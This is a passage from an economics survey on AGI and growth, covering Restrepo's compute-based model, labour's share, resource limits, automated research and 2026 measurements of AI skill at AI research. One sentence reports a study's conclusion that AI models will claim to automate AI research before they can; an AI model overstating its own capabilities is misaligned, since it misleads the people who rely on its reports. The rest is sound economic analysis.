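Restrepo measures machines by compute, Q, the number of computations that all the economy's computers can perform in a given time. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines need. Replacing one unit of human work on task i takes c_i units of compute, so the amount of the task that gets done is

$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{c_i}$$

where L_i and Q_i are the labour and compute that firms use on it. The first premise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which in this model means that c_i becomes finite for every task and settles at some positive value. The second is that Q grows without limit. AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but some tasks may need so much compute that firms leave them to people.

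Output is a function F of the amounts of all the tasks. F is smooth, increases with each task, and has constant returns to scale. It is also concave, so each extra unit of a task adds no more to output than the last. Cobb-Douglas and all CES functions meet these conditions.

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of the task or its marginal product does too. He suggests energy, food and logistics as examples. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the task's amount and marginal product both stay bounded. Hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

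This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the usual idea of a weak link. In a CES function, the marginal product of a task is proportional to (Y/X_i)^(1/σ), which grows without limit if Y does while X_i stays bounded. Every task is therefore a bottleneck for any finite σ, even σ = 2. At σ = 2 the economy could grow without more of the task, but the task would become so valuable that firms would eventually automate it.

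### Why output becomes linear

The proof is easiest to follow when every task is a bottleneck.

1. *Output grows without limit.* Firms could divide their compute equally among all the tasks. Under constant returns, doubling the compute would then double what the machines produce, so output is always at least some positive constant times Q.
2. *Machines end up doing part of every task.* Suppose people alone did one of them. The size of the workforce would limit its amount, so its marginal product would have to grow without limit. The marginal product of compute can't keep rising, because F is concave and the costs c_i have settled. At some point, moving compute to this task would add more output than it cost elsewhere.
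3. *A worker becomes equivalent to a quantity of compute.* Once machines do part of task i, an extra worker there frees c_i units of compute for use on other tasks. Firms are in effect dividing up a single pool of resources, R = Q + Σ c_i L_i.
4. *Output is proportional to the pool.* If R doubles, firms can double the amount of every task, and constant returns mean that output doubles too. The best percentage split of the pool stays the same.

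Output is therefore

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_i c_i L_i\right)$$

where A is the output from one unit of compute when firms divide it in the best way. People work on whichever of their possible tasks saves the most compute. The shape of F affects A and the moment at which the formula begins to hold, but nothing else in it.

This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that machines should make bread while people make wine. Restrepo answers that compute keeps growing but the workforce doesn't, so the economy would produce more and more bread but never any more wine. People can still specialise in wine, but machines have to make both.

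### The same economy under Cobb-Douglas and CES

Suppose output requires accounting and nursing. Replacing one unit of labour takes one unit of compute in accounting and four in nursing, and there is one unit of labour, which can do either. When machines do both, people work as nurses because that saves more compute. With Q units of compute, the pool is therefore R = Q + 4.

Under Cobb-Douglas, with Y = √(X₁X₂), firms split the pool evenly between the two tasks. That gives R/2 of accounting and R/8 of nursing, and output is R/4. Under CES with σ = ½, output is 2X₁X₂/(X₁ + X₂), and firms put two thirds of the pool into nursing because its high cost doesn't make them cut back on it as much. They get R/3 of accounting and R/6 of nursing, and output is 2R/9. The two economies are

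$$Y = 0.25\,(Q + 4) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = 0.222\,(Q + 4)$$

The table compares these results with output when machines can do only the accounting.

| Compute | Cobb-Douglas, accounting only | σ = ½, accounting only | Cobb-Douglas, both tasks | σ = ½, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 26 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 2.0 | 251 | 223 |

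With 1,000 units of compute and only human nurses, the Cobb-Douglas economy produces 16 times as much as the other. If machines can nurse, it produces 12.5 per cent more than the other at any level of compute. Other values of σ change the constant only moderately, to 0.20 when σ is zero and 0.31 when σ is 2.

The linear formula applies once Q reaches 4 under Cobb-Douglas, or 2 when σ is ½. With less compute, firms don't use machines as nurses because machines are more valuable in accounting.

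*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that an economy can also become linear before machines can do every task. This happens when there is too little capital to meet the automation condition of the basic task model. With four machines per worker, the condition fails once machines can do more than 80 per cent of tasks, and an extra machine then adds exactly as much output as an extra worker. The economy stays linear only while automation stays ahead of investment. In one of the paper's simulations, capital catches up and labour becomes scarce again after about nine years.

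### Growth, wages and labour's share

In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, but wages don't. A worker earns the value of the compute their work saves, A·c_i, which is 1.00 in the Cobb-Douglas example and 0.89 in the other.

Labour's share of income in the example is 4/(Q + 4) under both functions, because A multiplies both wages and output and so cancels. The share is 29 per cent with 10 units of compute and 0.4 per cent with 1,000. In general, it tends to zero as compute grows, and it depends on the c_i but not on σ.

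Restrepo gives some figures for how far labour's share could fall. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, which might reach 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If brain capacity is a fair guide to c_i, compute must double 13 times before machines match people and labour's share falls to half. Trammell and Korinek report that the compute of Nvidia's chips has recently doubled every ten months. At that pace, reaching this point would take 11 years, or 19 with the highest estimate for the brain.

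People can keep doing supplementary work, but their wages don't keep rising either. Suppose the second task is live music instead of nursing, still requiring four units of compute per unit, and output is X₁ + 3X₁X₂/(X₁ + X₂). As accounting expands, one more unit of music adds at most 3 to output, while the compute needed to produce it would add 4 if used for accounting. Firms therefore leave music to people, who earn about 3 however rich the economy becomes. If their work were worth more than the compute needed to replace it, machines would start doing it.

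Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy without AI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that output were worth more than their wages in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen when markets already allocate workers efficiently. In the example, people without machines split their time equally between the two tasks and earn 0.5, about half of what they earn once machines can do everything.

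### Smooth and sudden transitions

How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or know-how is the limiting factor.

When compute is scarce, the transition is gradual. If machines can do both jobs from the start, the Cobb-Douglas wage stays at 0.5 until there is one unit of compute, then rises to 1.00 at four units and stays there. With more tasks, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute within each group of workers, and the group's wage dips while its members move to other work. Total wages still rise throughout, as long as more compute in some tasks makes labour more valuable in others.

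When know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as someone discovers how, and wages can fall overnight. Suppose machines can't nurse until there are 1,000 units of compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, nurses by then earn 15.8. Once machines can nurse, output immediately rises from 31.6 to 251 and the wage drops to 1.00. With σ = ½, the wage falls only from 2.0 to 0.89. The production function therefore greatly affects how much workers lose in the transition, but barely affects their final wage.

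In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it is unclear whether workers would gain relative to today's partly automated economy. The example supports them, because nurses' pay falls from 15.8 to 1.00. Restrepo's theorem still holds, since 1.00 is twice what nurses would earn in a world without machines. The theorem also assumes that workers are paid their marginal product, and Thompson and colleagues add that owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to prevent this.

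### Compute that grows at a given rate and machines built from output

Restrepo next lets machines do research as well. In the notation used earlier, with φ as the exponent on existing ideas, long-run growth becomes

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\varphi}\right)$$

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. If φ is −2, as in Jones and Tonetti's calibrations, and compute grows by 20 per cent a year, output grows by about 27 per cent. The share of compute that goes to research affects the level of output but not this growth rate, as long as both research and production get some. Growth is faster than before, but steady.

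Restrepo takes g_Q, the growth rate of compute, as given. In this model, new ideas raise output, but a richer economy doesn't build chips any faster, so growth doesn't explode.

In the first singularity example from Aghion and colleagues, machines also do every task, but people build new machines out of saved output. This is the AK model again, in which output grows at the rate sA − d, and growth accelerates if A keeps improving.

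The accounting and nursing economy can follow either rule. In the last two rows of the table, people save 40 per cent of output, one unit of output makes one unit of compute, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year.

| How machines accumulate | Long-run growth, Cobb-Douglas | Long-run growth, σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 20% a year regardless of output | 20% | 20% |
| The same, with automated research and φ = −2 | 27% | 27% |
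| People build machines from output, A constant | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, with A improving 2% a year | rises without limit | rises without limit |

Output is linear in all eight cases, so whether growth is steady or accelerating depends on how the economy acquires machines. The production function still has some influence when people build machines from output, because A then affects the growth rate as well as the level of output. If automated research also improves A, growth can reach a finite-time singularity.

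Neither rule is fully realistic, but the second seems closer to how people acquire chips. Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in language models from 2014 to 2023 to increased investment in compute, which a richer economy can more easily afford. They urge economists to model the production of compute rather than assume its growth.

It is hard to say how fast a fully automated AK economy would grow. Korinek and Suh's simulation gives 18 per cent a year. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark but points out that it requires investing 56 per cent of output. With the same A of 0.5, an investment rate of 25 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, growth would be 7.5 per cent. Latham-Proença found no credible estimate of A for an economy whose capital includes robots, data centres, mines and the machinery to reproduce them.

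### The cost of compute

Restrepo's second premise fails if compute stops growing, and Thompson and colleagues give reasons why it might. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips that run many calculations in parallel, including those used for AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips, though algorithms have theoretical limits too.

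If compute becomes expensive to expand, the economy could settle with people still doing the most compute-intensive tasks because replacing them isn't worth the cost. Thompson and colleagues cite the computer vision study by Svanberg and coauthors, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if costs halved every year. That must refer to the most expensive tasks, because Aghion and Bunel take a figure of 80 per cent within ten years from the same study.

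High compute requirements delay Restrepo's result, but they prevent it only if compute stops growing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. With compute growing by 22 per cent a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and start on the physical work after 92. Bara puts labour's share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives 17 per cent with the same numbers.

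### Work that machines cannot replace

Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of compute can perform. Even one such task, if it is essential, makes the choice of production function decisive again. If output is Cobb-Douglas in cognitive and physical work, and people must do all the physical work, labour's share settles at the exponent on physical work. If σ were ½ instead of one, labour's share would rise towards 100 per cent as compute grew, and if σ were 2, it would fall towards zero.

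Thompson and colleagues think that some such tasks exist because customers want a human being to do them. Their example is sport, where much of what spectators pay for is the athletes' struggle. In the paper, Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. This is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport, where a better performance by a machine isn't what people want to see. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for a talk on the paper, Restrepo argues that athletes and artists would have to compete with AI entertainment, and that even an infinitely valued form of art would raise wages for only a select few.

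This last point is about which workers gain, and doesn't support the prediction for labour's share. If households always spent 10 per cent of their income on human performers, labour's share could never fall below 10 per cent, even if a handful of stars received all of that spending.

Society could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. But it might be hard to defend keeping human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

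Work of this kind need not stop growth. Thompson and colleagues themselves point out that machines only have to do a set of tasks that can sustain growth on its own, not every task. They give an example of a production function in which any single task would be enough.

Their objection about consumer demand concerns constant returns. Restrepo's F includes people's preferences as well as technology, so constant returns imply that people who become twice as rich buy twice as much of everything. In reality they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. This could slow the growth of living standards if those goods take a lot of compute. It wouldn't restore labour's share as long as machines could make them, because a worker would still earn only the value of the compute their work saves. The objection is much stronger if demand shifts towards work that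 people value because a human does it.

### Land, energy and materials

Restrepo's proof assumes that firms need only compute and labour. Thompson and colleagues object that rare minerals and energy could limit growth even with AGI, because firms can't produce them from human work or its machine equivalent.

Suppose natural resources are fixed in quantity and initially earn 5 per cent of income, like land in the earlier example from Hanson's model. Let R again be the pool of compute and labour. If R and resources combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, output is proportional to R^0.95. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year regardless of output, fixed resources lower long-run growth only from 20 to 19 per cent.

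Limited resources have a larger effect when people build machines from output. Each new machine has fewer resources to work with, so the return on investment falls, and Korinek and Suh find that growth eventually stops if technology doesn't improve. If technology does improve, Trammell and Korinek's growth rate follows the same formula as Zeira's model, with α at 0.95. At 1 per cent TFP growth, output grows by 20 per cent a year, over ten times the rate in an economy with a capital share of one third. This growth rate is steady, whereas in the AK model it would accelerate.

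If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and everything else is below one, fixed resources limit output, just as a fixed workforce does in a CES function. For example, if σ is ½, output starts at 1 and the resource share starts at 5 per cent, output cannot exceed 20.

| Increase in R | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Resource share, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
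| 10-fold | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% | 3.5 |
| 100-fold | 79 | 16.8 | 84% | 3.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 708 | 19.6 | 98% | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 20 | 100% | 3.6 |

In the last three columns, resources start with a small share of income because they are plentiful relative to machines and workers, but they would earn nearly all income if machines became abundant enough.

The ceiling rises if people learn to get more out of the same resources. It doubles if resource productivity doubles, so long-run growth equals the growth rate of resource productivity. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found evidence of this in American data on fossil fuel. In the short run, firms can hardly substitute capital and labour for energy. But energy-saving technology improved much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which implies considerable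 substitution over longer periods. A low short-run σ is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling decades later.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit is close. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in the earth's crust, though at low concentrations. The energy margin is large at ordinary growth rates, but if energy use grew by 20 per cent a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the earth in about 47 years.

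Fixed resources also weaken Restrepo's result that workers gain. Under Cobb-Douglas with a 5 per cent resource share, a thousandfold increase in R lowers wages by 29 per cent, because workers share the same resources with far more machines. Workers in a zone without AI would no longer be sure of their old wages either, since they would have to outbid the AI economy for land. Restrepo points out that total income from wages and land would still be higher than without AI, though workers who own no land could be worse off.

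## What happens when research is automated

Many of the explosive results so far depend on a loop in which machines make discoveries that lead to better machines. Whether this loop produces explosive growth depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the tasks or inputs of research, and on φ, which describes how much past ideas help or hinder new ones. Economists disagree about both. For research in AI itself, the only direct estimates of σ support opposite conclusions.

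### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion and colleagues simplify the production of goods to Y = A·L and apply the task model to research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\varphi}\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here A is the stock of ideas and X_i is the amount of research task i that gets done. If machines do a share b of the tasks and S researchers do the rest, this becomes

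$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\varphi} F(BK, CS)$$

where F, B and C are the same as in the production of goods, with b in place of β.

The growth rate of ideas is therefore F/A^(1−φ). If φ is one, a constant research effort keeps ideas growing at a constant rate. If φ is below one, effort has to increase by a factor of 2^(1−φ) every time the stock of ideas doubles, or growth slows. That factor is about 1.4 when φ is ½, 2 when φ is zero, and 8 when φ is −2, the value that Jones and Tonetti use.

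Economists offer two main reasons why ideas might get harder to find. People may find the easy ones first, like anglers who fish out a pond, and each generation of researchers has to learn more before it can add anything. Aghion and colleagues think AI could relieve the second problem, because a machine can absorb far more existing knowledge than a person. But if the easy ideas are running out, better researchers "would not change what is in the pond".

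### A one-time rise in automation

Suppose machines go from doing half of all research tasks to doing three quarters, and automation then stops. With σ at ½, C rises from 4 to 16, as in the earlier example with goods. As capital accumulates, researchers become the scarce input, so research effort ends up four times what it would otherwise have been. If φ is below one, the extra research makes the economy richer without changing its long-run growth rate. The stock of ideas ends up 4^(1/(1−φ)) times as large, which is 1.6 times when φ is −2 and four times when φ is zero. Growth stays four times as fast only if φ is exactly one.

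When σ equals one, the same change raises long-run growth, because machines are permanently more important in research and a richer economy can afford more of them. When σ is above one, growth can explode without any further automation.

The table shows long-run growth in output per person for two values of φ, when the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1 per cent a year.

| | φ = −2, half automated | φ = −2, three quarters | φ = 0.1, half automated | φ = 0.1, three quarters |
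|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| σ = 1 | 0.40% | 0.44% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| σ above 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | explodes | explodes |

When φ is 0.1, the choice of production function determines whether growth is ordinary, fast or explosive. The choice hardly matters when φ is −2, because even an unlimited supply of machine researchers cannot keep up with how quickly ideas get harder to find. The explosion in the bottom row requires φ to be above zero, though that threshold would be lower if machines in this model also helped to make goods.

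### How large the first jump could be

A change that leaves long-run growth alone could still transform a few decades. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how far AI could speed up a field immediately. (This is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose work with Tonetti came earlier.)

In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and gives each task to either machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Machines initially account for a share s of its spending. If they become m times as productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of [(1−s) + s·m^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)). This is the same factor as for an economy whose workers can change jobs, because the laboratory moves money towards the tasks that machines don't do. In American and OECD data, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so s is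 about one third. If σ is ½, infinitely productive machines would make research 2.25 times as fast. But much of the non-labour third goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI improves only half of that third, the limit is 1.44 times.

AI can also take over tasks from researchers. If people keep a fraction u of the tasks they now do and machines are infinitely good at everything else, the speedup is (u(1−s))^(−1/(1−σ)). The table uses s = ⅓.

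| Researchers' tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | no limit |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | no limit |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 | no limit |
| 90% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 | no limit |
| All | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration that came with the industrial revolution. At σ = ½, this requires AI to take over a little more than half of researchers' tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If those geniuses could do less than half of researchers' tasks, no number of them would be enough to reach Jones's threshold.

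Automating every research task is not enough either if the machines are mediocre. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. If they took over the rest with only the same cost advantage over people, research would again become just 2.25 times as fast.

Jones takes σ to be about ½, partly because a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones found a median value near that across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared research done by different people, not different machines. It is good evidence that a weak contributor lowers a team's performance, but weaker evidence of what a laboratory could do with a million AI systems.

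The speedups also fade when φ is below one. After a 225-fold jump, growth returns to its old rate once the stock of ideas has increased about sixfold if φ is −2, or 225-fold if φ is zero.

### Automation that continues

If machines keep taking over a constant fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, growth can stay permanently higher even when σ is below one. Aghion and colleagues find that ideas then grow at

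$$g_A = \frac{\frac{x}{1-\sigma} + n}{1-\varphi}$$

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. As in the production of goods, automation works like an improvement in labour. There is no estimate of x for research as a whole. With the 1.7 per cent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business, σ at 0.3, φ at zero and n at 1 per cent, ideas grow by 3.4 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent without automation.

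The formula assumes there are always enough machines. With φ at −2, it gives growth of 1.1 per cent a year, but at that pace the capital stock grows by only 2.1 per cent a year, while researchers' effective labour, CS, grows by 3.4 per cent. Machines become the scarce input, and growth settles at 0.5 per cent. Research can thus run short of machines even while some tasks still require people.

### Full automation and the date of the singularity

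In Aghion and colleagues' second example of a singularity, machines do every research task, so dA/dt = K·A^φ. Workers still make the goods, and people build machines from saved output. Better ideas raise output, which allows people to build more machines, so Aghion and colleagues begin by replacing K with A. The result is the equation used earlier to introduce finite-time singularities, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), in which A becomes infinite at the date 1/(φA₀^φ). Because the initial growth rate g₀ is A₀^φ, the date is also 1/(φg₀). If ideas grow by 2 per cent a year at first, the singularity is 100 years away when φ is ½ and 500 years away when φ is 0.1. If automation immediately raises growth to 20 per cent, it is 10 and 50 years away, respectively.

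None of this happens unless φ is positive. When φ is negative, growth slows down even though human researchers no longer limit it. Under full automation, growth therefore no longer depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between people and machines, but it still depends on φ.

The two-variable model with K has the same threshold as long as workers make all the goods. If goods production is Cobb-Douglas and machines do a share α of the work, the condition loosens to φ > −α/(1−α). If α is one third, φ must be above −½. If φ is −2, machines must do more than two thirds of ordinary production, as well as all the research, to meet the condition. Trammell and Korinek's survey similarly finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

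Aghion and colleagues also raise a problem with incentives. A firm profits from an invention only until a better one comes along. If AI makes better inventions arrive almost instantly, and one step of research still needs people, firms may no longer find it worthwhile to pay for that step. Growth would then taper off. This problem applies to research that firms fund because they expect to profit from it, so governments could counteract it by funding the human step themselves.

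### Why AI researchers could run short of compute

Research on AI could feed back on itself faster than other research, because a better algorithm lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this loop could explode while the number of chips stays fixed. Their model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\varphi} F(K_R, L)^{\lambda}, \qquad L = H + \frac{A K_I}{c}$$

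up to a constant, where A is now the quality of a laboratory's algorithms. K_R is the compute it uses for experiments and K_I is the compute that runs AI researchers. H is the number of human researchers, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is one. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers who get in each other's way. F is a CES function in which compute has weight γ.

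As algorithms improve, L grows without limit but K_R does not. The condition for an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments:

| | Condition for an explosion | With λ = 1, φ = 0.25, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.25, no explosion |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.75, no explosion |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.25, explosion |

If σ is below one, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. An explosion then requires φ to be above one, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have produced it without AI.

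Compute can be a bottleneck even when the researchers are software, because AI researchers, like human ones, often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A laboratory with enough compute for ten large training runs a month can still do only ten when its staff grows from a thousand to a million, though the extra staff can choose those ten more carefully. The laboratory can also move chips from running researchers to running experiments, but if half of its chips are already used for experiments, this can at most double the number of runs.

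Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms may not let researchers run more useful experiments. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model, a more efficient algorithm improves the experiments and the best model equally. The number of near-frontier experiments then depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which better algorithms don't change.

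### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over this period. If the laboratories responded by increasing compute per employee more than proportionally, compute and labour are gross substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. As models got larger, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and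 labor are used in fixed proportions.

Suppose compute and labour start with equal shares of cost, and a laboratory gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips. Its research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero.

Both numbers are open to doubt. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. It also means that the second regression tries to explain training compute divided by headcount using training compute as one of the explanatory variables, so training compute largely cancels out. The remaining finding is that, for training runs of a given size, headcount did not fall when wages rose relative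 to the price of compute. This is weak evidence for fixed proportions, because fast-growing companies hire people for many reasons.

The first estimate depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu write that their checks always gave the same qualitative answer, and most of them put σ between 1.5 and 2.8. But when they calculate the price of compute differently, σ is 0.89, which by their own condition rules out an explosion unless φ is above one. Still, 0.89 is close enough to one that the ceiling on research effort is high, about 325 times the initial level if cost shares start equal, and a laboratory could make a great deal of progress before reaching it.

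Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate from small models to large ones as constant. If AI keeps improving it, the number of effective experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers, and even a σ of zero would not stop the loop.

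### Feedback between software, chips and the rest of the economy

Chips do not stay fixed for long. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model several research sectors that improve one another. Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector helps research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

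A stripped-down Cobb-Douglas version shows how they combine. The amount of AI labour is the product of software quality, chip quality and the quantity of chips, which grows with output. Let b be the share of research in each sector that AI does, and let r be the percentage by which a sector's technology eventually improves when its research effort rises by 1 per cent. Growth explodes if

$$b_{\text{soft}}\,r_{\text{soft}} + b_{\text{chip}}\,r_{\text{chip}} + \frac{b_{\text{rest}}\,r_{\text{rest}}}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

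The terms are added together because all three kinds of progress increase the supply of AI labour, which speeds up research in every sector. The division by 1−α in the last term accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy builds.

If AI does all software research but no other research, r for software has to exceed one. If AI also does 5 per cent of research elsewhere, the threshold is lower. With α at one third and the values of r mentioned earlier, about 5 for semiconductors and one third for the whole economy, semiconductors contribute 0.25 and the rest of the economy contributes 0.025, so r for software only has to exceed 0.725. Most of this reduction comes from semiconductors, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of r for that sector.

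In Davidson and Halperin's simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, the same combination of full automation in software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

That 5 per cent matters much less if σ is below one in the other sectors. AI labour's share of research costs, which replaces b in the condition above, then falls as AI labour becomes abundant. With σ at ½, a hundredfold increase in AI labour per human researcher cuts that share from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. An explosion would then need a high r in software or continuing automation in the other sectors. This is consistent with Davidson and Halperin's finding that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough.

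### How good AI was at AI research in 2026

The growth models above treat the automated share and the quality of AI researchers as free parameters, though several groups tried to measure parts of them in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI models were quickly improving at the skills that speed up AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. If AI can write and run the code for experiments, the limiting skill may be deciding which ones are worth running.

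*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated that skill. It gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, on a single chip with a 40-hour limit. The score, called the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time a model and the best expert on that problem needed to reach the same result.

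Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' multipliers had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from one chip as the expert gets from 2.3 chips running one after another. If multipliers kept doubling every 3 months, a fixed stock of research compute would in effect grow 16-fold each year.

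The quality of a model's best solution, regardless of how much compute it used, improved much more slowly than the speed of reaching it. Quality doubled every 14.6 months, and its growth did not accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the result reflects the limits of 40-hour projects as much as those of AI.

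When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently. This bears directly on σ because it suggests that thinking can replace some experiments. But the interval around that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be noise.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the probability of an explosion from better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the trend applies at the scale of leading laboratories, but their tasks needed one chip and usually took under ten minutes to score. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case is about experiments nearly as large as the best models, and TasteVal does not test experiments of that size. Models also did about half as well when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring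 method in four of the tasks, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

AI did much worse when the task was to invent something. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI research, but will claim that it can. The test compares AI with a single human discovery, so it can't give a reliable rate of progress, but it is closer than TasteVal to the research that the growth models assume.

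Overall, the evidence fits high automation of coding and routine experiments, and low automation of invention. That puts AI research somewhere in the middle rows of Benjamin Jones's table, where the forecast depends most on σ.

### What would settle the dispute

Laboratories' accounts could provide a lot of evidence about σ. AI researchers are getting cheaper relative to experiments, so laboratories should spend a growing share of their research budgets on experiments if σ is below one, and on running AI researchers if it is above one. Checking this requires figures that separate the compute used for experiments, for AI researchers and for training new models. The same figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant one third.

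An experiment would be more convincing, because companies change many things at once. A laboratory could randomly give some teams extra chips and others extra AI researchers, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan such experiments. Repeating them with larger training runs would also show whether results from small models hold for larger ones, and therefore which of their two versions to believe.

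Measuring the automation of research requires a list of the tasks researchers do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research with something like O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. Regular surveys could show whether the remaining tasks are being automated at a steady rate or whether progress has stalled on a few.

Such a list could still miss the most important task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post about tests on unpublished research questions, points out that some bottlenecks are invisible until others are gone. For example, few people knew how important good training environments for AI agents would be until laboratories had a use for them.

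φ is the hardest to pin down. Economists can estimate it by comparing past research effort with past progress in algorithms, but a field that has been easy to search may stop being so. The best test would be a period in which AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. If algorithms improve faster and keep doing so, both σ and φ are favourable to an explosion. A burst of progress that soon fades would point to a low φ or to a ceiling from scarce compute, and adding chips would show which, since more compute lifts the ceiling but does not make ideas any easier to find.

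## How substitutable tasks and inputs are in the data

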